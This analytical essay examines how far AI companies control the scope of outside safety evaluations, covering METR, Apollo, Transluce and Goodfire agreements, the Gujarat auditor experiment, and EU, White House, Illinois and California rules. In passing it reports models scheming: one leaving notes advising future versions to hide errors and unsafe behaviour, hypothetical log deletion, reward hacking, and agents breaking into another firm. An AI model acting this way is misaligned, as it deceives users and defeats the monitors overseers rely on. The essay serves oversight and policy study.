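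Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. A regulator chooses the examiner and decides what to look at, and the bank can't offer a narrower job to a different examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR, can move evaluators between tiers, and could decline to renew an agreement. Even so, METR's subject is the company's risks and practices as a whole, so there are few topics it would need permission to consider.

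### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. The assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", and each assessor has a different job.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. Transluce, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

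The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR and three of OpenAI's. Where a term is marked "unconfirmed", neither side's public account settles it.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Four claims about subversion by models | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
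| Who set the scope | Anthropic set the access tier; METR chooses its methods and criteria | Agreed between them, but narrower than METR had proposed | Agreed between them, for named claims, models and periods | Agreed between them |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged material, usually model architecture | Other training runs, in the first phase | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Models and documents that OpenAI has not approved |
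| Freedom within the scope | Broad | METR sets priorities and designs its own searches and experiments | Apollo can run its own tests of the claims | Transluce can run its own tests |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to colleagues | Unconfirmed | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
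| Payment | METR uses its own money | METR takes none from AI companies | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Redaction and publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can challenge | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Two reports; Apollo can explain what redactions do to its conclusions | Transluce publishes, but not results on internal-only models |

Goodfire's terms are harder to compare because the public description offers little beyond the phrase "deep access". Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be odd to count it as an independent check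 on them.

OpenAI largely chose the questions when it chose these four evaluators. Apollo studies scheming, Goodfire studies model internals, and each got an assignment in its speciality. This is a sensible way to hire experts, but it makes gaps between the specialities easy to miss. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's practices.

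Transluce comes closest to reviewing a scope. It will examine which kinds of behaviour OpenAI's alignment evaluations cover, and how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It could tell OpenAI that a whole category of behaviour is missing. Since OpenAI's staff will presumably keep using these evaluations, a gap that Transluce finds could affect the tests of many later models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises "independent insights to the company and to the public". But if a gap showed up only in results from an internal model, the public would not see those results.

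### What METR proposed and what it got

On 14 October, METR had set out what it considered a proper assessment. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The assessment would try to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Ideally, evaluators would get about the same access to code and infrastructure as employees who work on similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That access would include the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack.

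In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI describes the scope it agreed to as "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which had called for a wide survey of the ways models act against their developers' intentions. METR gets access to one training run. It can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and read rollouts, which are records of the model's attempts at training and test tasks. It can also read the records of the systems that monitor for misbehaviour.

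Within that run, METR can "independently set assessment priorities and iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments". Suppose METR notices in early rollouts that the model sometimes deletes its logs after a failed task. It could search the whole run for similar deletions and compare the rate at different checkpoints. If the rate rose, it could postpone other planned work and set up new tasks to find out what provokes the behaviour. As the agreement is worded, OpenAI would not have to approve each step. OpenAI's description of the work includes failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed, so METR can look for kinds of failure that OpenAI had not listed.

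This freedom is real, but it covers only the one run. If METR suspected that agents used by OpenAI's staff were deleting logs in the same way, it would need a new agreement to check. It also couldn't say how common the problem was across the company. Suppose OpenAI carried out ten comparable runs in a year and its monitors missed a serious failure in two of them. A perfect examination of one run picked at random would have a 20% chance of finding one of those failures. The odds would be better if the examined run were large and serious failures were more common in large runs.

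OpenAI's choice of run is reasonable in itself. A company looking for an easy report would more likely have offered a small, old run. There is also a technical reason to examine reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that as this kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favour what a task's grader prefers over what users ask for.

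Time and staff may limit METR as much as the written scope does. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack reported that there was so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The records of OpenAI's largest training run are likely to be much larger than the material from that attack. OpenAI's terms refer to agreed "resources" but don't specify an amount.

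METR has widened an OpenAI scope before, just by asking. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the Hugging Face investigation, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators pointed out gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set on the last visit. So an evaluator chosen by the company can get more than the company first offered, at least when the evaluator is well known and the incident is already public.

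METR and Redwood praised the access they ended up with in the same investigation, but they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. The Indian Express quotes Rumman Chowdhury as saying that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

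### Apollo's right to report what it could not assess

In late September, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing "requires embedded evaluators with employee-equivalent access". It wrote that many of the gravest risks arise while a company is still using a model internally and depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model, so tests of the finished model shortly before release come too late. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted considerably less access than an employee has.

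Its agreement covers four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The questions are well chosen. OpenAI had already found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will receive relevant code and data, along with the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

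UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo would often have to take OpenAI's word for which reason applied, since checking would require seeing the data.

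Apollo's main protection is what it calls meta-transparency, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In each of its two reports, Apollo will set out its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect a reader's ability to judge the result. This resembles a financial auditor's qualified opinion. A reader would learn, for example, that Apollo had tested three of the four claims but couldn't test the one about internal use because OpenAI withheld the usage records.

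Of the terms OpenAI agreed to, this one does the most to expose a narrow scope. Without it, readers who saw favourable results on three claims might assume the fourth had caused no trouble. But it doesn't make anyone run the missing test, and it works best for questions already on the list. Apollo is free to say that its four claims leave out fraud and biological weapons, but readers have little reason to expect a report on scheming to discuss them.

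The rules on conversations with staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to. If someone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

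Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week in October. Apollo may look for the gap in the monitoring records, if it has them. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which reveals what someone has said, and OpenAI could often guess who. There are fair reasons to require confirmation, since an engineer may be mistaken and gossip is poor evidence. But after the October dismissals, an engineer might not mention the monitor at all, and if Apollo never learns of the limitation, it can't report it.

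### OpenAI's reply to its critics

Critics focused on how far the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The three dismissed researchers all considered the terms a retreat from "employee-like access". Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each.

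OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns to help establish best practice. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". In its announcement, OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and, ITPro reports, linked them to its commitments under the September White House accord.

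The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ so much, but it explains less well why some are narrow. Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted a proposal that METR had published. OpenAI could fairly reply that Anthropic had more practice, because METR had tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from the inside early in 2026. Anthropic also started its newer evaluators on narrow terms. But METR was not new to OpenAI, which still gave it a narrow first phase.

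Security is a better argument for working in phases. A company whose agents had broken into another firm in July had reason to be careful about who could see its internal systems, and six weeks of work without a leak is a stronger argument for giving a team broader access than any contract. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall well short of the pledge, but also that they are valuable and that OpenAI picked credible partners without being forced to.

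Two parts of the plan will help show whether it is really a first phase. OpenAI and METR have "preliminarily agreed" on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which they intend to be broader but have yet to scope. Transluce expects a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model. If both go ahead on those terms, evaluators chosen by OpenAI will have widened their scopes within a few months. If the scopes stay the same, the critics' reading will look much stronger.

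### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The agreements can show what an evaluator may do, but not how being chosen and paid by the builder changes what the evaluator does. The best evidence on that comes from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

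The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors, who all received the same fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

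Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot). Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, as one would expect if many auditors had invented passing readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

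Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system, in which a different party chose and paid them. So it seems unlikely that the old system had merely attracted dishonest people.

This is strong evidence on whether auditors report truthfully, and it should worry anyone who relies on a builder-funded evaluator such as Faculty. The size of the effect would probably be different for AI evaluators. The Gujarat auditors competed on price for routine work that few people read, whereas an evaluator of Anthropic's models works under intense public scrutiny. The experiment also changed assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. METR's refusal of company money matches only the change in payment, because the companies still choose METR and nobody routinely repeats a sample of its work.

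The experiment is much weaker evidence about who should choose a scope. Gujarat's rules specified which pollutants an auditor had to measure, so auditors could falsify a reading but had no say in what was measured. Both groups had the same scope, so the difference between them can't show whether independent auditors would have chosen a better one. If the rules had left out a pollutant, the reformed auditors would have reported truthfully on the others but not covered the missing one.

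There is still an argument for extending the result, because an auditor whom the plant can't dismiss can ask for another measurement without risking the job, and a plant that can't choose its auditor can't look for one with a narrow view of the work. In the shop's case, drawing a firm at random raises the chance of testing the clerk's login from zero to 40%. This argument rests on incentives, though, and the Gujarat numbers don't measure the effect.

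Random assignment would also be harder to arrange in AI. The Gujarat auditors all did roughly the same job, so any of them could go to any plant. Goodfire couldn't replace SecureBio on a chapter about biological weapons. An evaluator could be drawn at random from the few organisations qualified for a subject, but somebody would first have to choose the subject, and that choice sets most of the scope.

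An experiment on scoping would have to record what evaluators ask for. A company that releases several models a year could alternate between evaluators it picks and evaluators assigned by a funding pool, and have each propose a scope before any negotiation. Comparing the proposals with the final agreements would show which group asked for more and which gave up more. A handful of companies would produce too few cases for firm statistics. METR's October proposal and OpenAI's footnote already allow one such comparison, but only because both sides published them.

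## Whether law should decide who sets the scope

OpenAI can drop the broader assessments it has discussed with METR and Transluce, and Anthropic can decline to renew its agreement with METR. People who want binding rules see this as the main weakness of voluntary scopes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says AI companies "have all the bargaining power", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

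Supporters of voluntary arrangements answer that testing methods are too immature to write into law. Some researchers describe problems that support this, though they weren't arguing against regulation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents, adds many sources of variation to the result. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient. A legislature that chose a method now might lock in a bad one for years.

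But a law can require outside testing and still let the builder decide what the testers look at. Readers of existing rules and agreements therefore need to check both whether they require independent testers and whether they require an independently set scope.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but it doesn't require them to hire outsiders to do so. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. A company can follow the Code or show compliance in some other way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

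The Code's first draft called for independent expert testing before release, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), no longer names the Office as a tester. It requires companies that sign to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the companies' own evaluations.

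A company needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which the company judges itself from its forecast of the risks, scores on quick benchmark tests and any known differences between the models. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

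The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and free from its control "in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations". This protects the evaluator's freedom to reach its own conclusions but not its freedom to choose what to test, so a security firm that received a narrow scope and reported honestly on it would meet the definition.

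The Code settles part of the scope. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. But the evaluators test for the risks identified through this process, and the Code doesn't specify who chooses the attackers, the methods or the standard of success.

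In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have published any conclusions. The AI Office met the Code's signatories on 17 July, but CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a meeting about monitoring models after release, managing systemic risk, and copyright. Even if the workshop led to strict standards for who may test, those standards would not settle what gets tested.

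The European Commission has stronger powers when it evaluates a model itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it specify the access it needs and the deadline. Access can extend to the source code, the model's weights, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can include every level of access the company gives its own employees, and more. If necessary, the Commission can make the company switch off logging that would trace what the evaluators do. The Future of Life Institute wrote in April, in comments on the draft, that companies typically restrict outside evaluators to black-box access.

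The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work. The company may object that an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but it can't pick a different one. This power is the closest thing to an independent scope that the EU has adopted for AI, but the Commission has no duty to use it on any particular model.

The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify them, but the Commission would have to weigh those agreements, and few experienced evaluators have no ties to AI providers.

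### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

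The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a shop sets its payment check to stop any refund above $500. The auditor tries a $600 refund, sees the check stop it, and reports that the control operates as intended. A thief who sends 1,000 requests for $499 still gets $499,000. The auditor did the job correctly, but the job didn't include asking whether a limit on single refunds was enough.

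The accord names some subjects for the internal controls: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. If major risks fall outside a scope, she writes, "customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system". Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends, but her point about narrow scopes is sound. As a remedy, she asks that reports state what the assessor excluded, but not that assessors choose the scope.

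The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified them as written, American law would require independent testers but let the builder set the scope.

### Illinois and the contents of a safety framework

Illinois has passed the first US law that requires AI companies to undergo outside audits. The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois modelled much of it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

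Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the result, and that its pay can't depend on what it finds. The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published.

The audit covers whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the company writes itself. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest" because a company discloses its safety policies and an outsider verifies that it follows them. Nobody has to attack the system. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, among other subjects.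 The company still has a good deal of freedom in what it promises about each.

Suppose one shop promises in its framework to test its refund tool against hidden instructions every three months, then skips a quarter. Its auditor will report a failure. If another shop promises to test "as appropriate" and runs no tests at all, its auditor may find nothing wrong. The first shop tested more but has the worse report, which gives it a reason to promise less next year. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

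Companies already promise little in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by copying each other.

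One group of criteria covers open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has listed. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find such risks, because their frameworks focus on predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An Illinois auditor who carefully checked one of these frameworks would learn little about whether the company had looked for other risks.

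The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do more open-ended testing than it promises. But an auditor who checks compliance works from the same written commitments. The raters used a standard that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped develop, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement.

### Licensed verifiers in California and Congress

The policy nonprofit Fathom wants governments to license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. CNBC (2026) reports that Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators who depend on the AI companies for income might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could give evaluators a reason to be strict if the government revoked the licences of those who weren't.

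California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in September 2026. One creates what CNBC quotes as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for IVOs, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The descriptions match SB 813 and AB 1405. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July. Licensed verifiers are a central part of it, and Fathom helped draft the language. It was still a bill in October. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using IVOs.

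A registry or a licence governs who does the testing. Much of what a verifier tests depends on the criteria it applies, so the important question is who writes them. The public descriptions of these measures don't make that clear, or whether a company could choose its own verifier. If it could, a licence wouldn't stop the kind of selection that worried critics of the embedded evaluators. The shop's manager could still hire any of the three firms that hadn't asked about the clerk, since all three might hold valid licences.

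Anthropic supported both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has also backed the IVO provision in the FRONTIER Act and wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement. A company may have good reasons to want one national rule instead of several state ones. But its support is weak evidence that the rules would be demanding, since companies rarely endorse a law they expect to find very inconvenient.

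### Guidance and proposals

Some documents without legal force could still shape the law, because lawmakers often borrow from existing standards. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from ten members including the EU, the US and Kenya, released guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* advises them to "specify the scope of what is being covered and acknowledge any excluded aspects". That would make exclusions visible, but the advice assumes that the evaluator can define the test's objectives and gives no help when the client has already defined them.

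The guidance also doesn't cover red teaming, so it doesn't give legislators an international standard for red-team scopes. It deals with automated tests that use existing questions and machine scoring, and excludes adversarial testing, tests of AI agents and studies of how models tend to behave. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a more ambitious proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who wrote it with co-authors. Under it, auditors would cover a whole company and could change the scope as they went. This would give outsiders more control than the accord or the Illinois law does, but the proposal binds nobody unless a company accepts it or a government adopts it.

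The table summarises the position in mid-November 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that public descriptions leave the point open.

| Instrument | Status | Independent testers? | Independent scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; companies may comply another way | Yes, with two exemptions | Partly; it fixes four risks but not the tests |
| EU rules for the Commission's own evaluations | In force since 10 August 2026 | Yes, if the Commission appoints experts | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate |
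| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Yes, to check the company's controls | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, with no duty to attack the system | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | A framework for verifiers and a registry of auditors; duty to use them unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | Licensed verifiers | Unconfirmed |
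| International network's guidance | Released July 2026; advice only | No; it advises those who exist | No; evaluators should state exclusions |
| SaferAI's rating of frameworks | Published December 2025 | No; it scores companies' promises | No; it scores open-ended red teaming |
| AVERI's proposal | Published 2026 | Yes | Largely |

### Whether a legal scope would go out of date

Suppose a law lists all 20 attack paths known for refund assistants, and thieves invent four more each year. After three years the list covers 20 of 32 paths, or about 63%. A shop could then pass every legally required test, and truthfully advertise that it had, while leaving more than a third of the paths untested.

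Most of the broad categories in the Code of Practice, now sixteen months old, have lasted well. In two places the Code covered more than a company's own list did. It includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework three months before the Code came out, so a company that follows the Code has to consider that risk even if its own framework doesn't mention it. The Code also requires protection against insiders, including senior managers and researchers, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its promise on insiders in May 2025.

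The Code covers the flattering GPT-4o update less clearly. It defines manipulation in terms of "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behaviour, and flattering everybody may not be strategic. Companies must also look for risks beyond the four listed, and the Code gives public mental health as an example of where to look. Whether a company would have found the flattery that way depends on how thoroughly it searched.

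The more precise parts of the Code may become outdated sooner. It defines typical outside attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The drafters had good reason to be specific, because a company can't test its defences against a thief without a definition of the thief's abilities. But AI agents can now break into another company's network, so €1 million may buy a much stronger attack than it did in July 2025.

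A law can avoid some of this by setting the procedure for choosing what to test, without listing the targets itself. Under the EU's rules for banks, each bank lists its own critical functions and the authority approves the choice. The authority still needs people who can recognise a bad list.

The worry about testing to a checklist is stronger, because an official has to be able to check whether a company complied, and a score is easier to check than a tester's judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading favours things that machines can score easily, even when they are poor measures of what matters.

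But voluntary scopes have the same problem. The twelve companies built their frameworks around predefined categories without being forced to, and Stelling and colleagues found that most made almost no commitment to look beyond them. On this evidence, freedom from legal lists hasn't led companies to promise much exploration.

### Whether voluntary scopes have widened

Voluntary access grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access about five weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI announced its four agreements a month after that. In Illinois, the first audits will come almost 18 months after the law was signed. Supporters of voluntary arrangements can fairly say that companies moved faster than a legislature could have made them, and in METR's case went further than Illinois will require.

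Pressure alone doesn't reliably produce a wide scope, however. Before OpenAI released Astra, SecureBio tested the model's biological abilities. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced its scope to fit but then received four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

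That test took place after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny, but before Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. The next release would be a fairer basis for judging that promise. If SecureBio or a similar evaluator gets 20 days then, voluntary scopes will have widened by an amount outsiders can measure.

Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and that readers often couldn't tell a sensible revision from a retreat because the companies published no record of the changes. METR's 2026 pilot let a company leave without public notice. Legislatures can change laws too, but they usually have to vote in public.

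It is also hard to say how much of the widening was voluntary. Illinois enacted its audit law in July, the same month the FRONTIER Act reached Congress, and California's bills became law in September. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises while legislators were deciding what to require, and OpenAI linked its agreements to the accord. If the prospect of regulation pushed companies to open up, the recent progress doesn't show what they would do without it.

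Money gives evaluators some independence from both companies and lawmakers. According to CNBC, METR said in August that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. An evaluator with that much funding can turn down a scope it considers too narrow, but it can't make the company offer a better one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

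California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four agreements, ITPro reports. The suit accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety. It could affect later scopes, but it can't have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had been finalising contracts with assessors since October.

A court hearing a lawsuit of this kind may examine whether a company took enough care, and what the company chose not to test could affect the court's decision. The court doesn't ordinarily appoint testers or write a scope. Each side in a civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so a scope that OpenAI wrote for its own staff might become evidence.

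The prospect of defending its exclusions to a judge gives a company a reason to think harder about them, but also a reason not to write them down. After an accident, a memo that rejects a test as too expensive is easier to use against the company than a scope that never mentioned the test. A legal duty to list every exclusion with a reason, like the one the EU imposes on its banks, would remove the option of leaving exclusions unrecorded. The White House accord doesn't include such a duty, and neither does the Illinois law, as far as the published summaries show.
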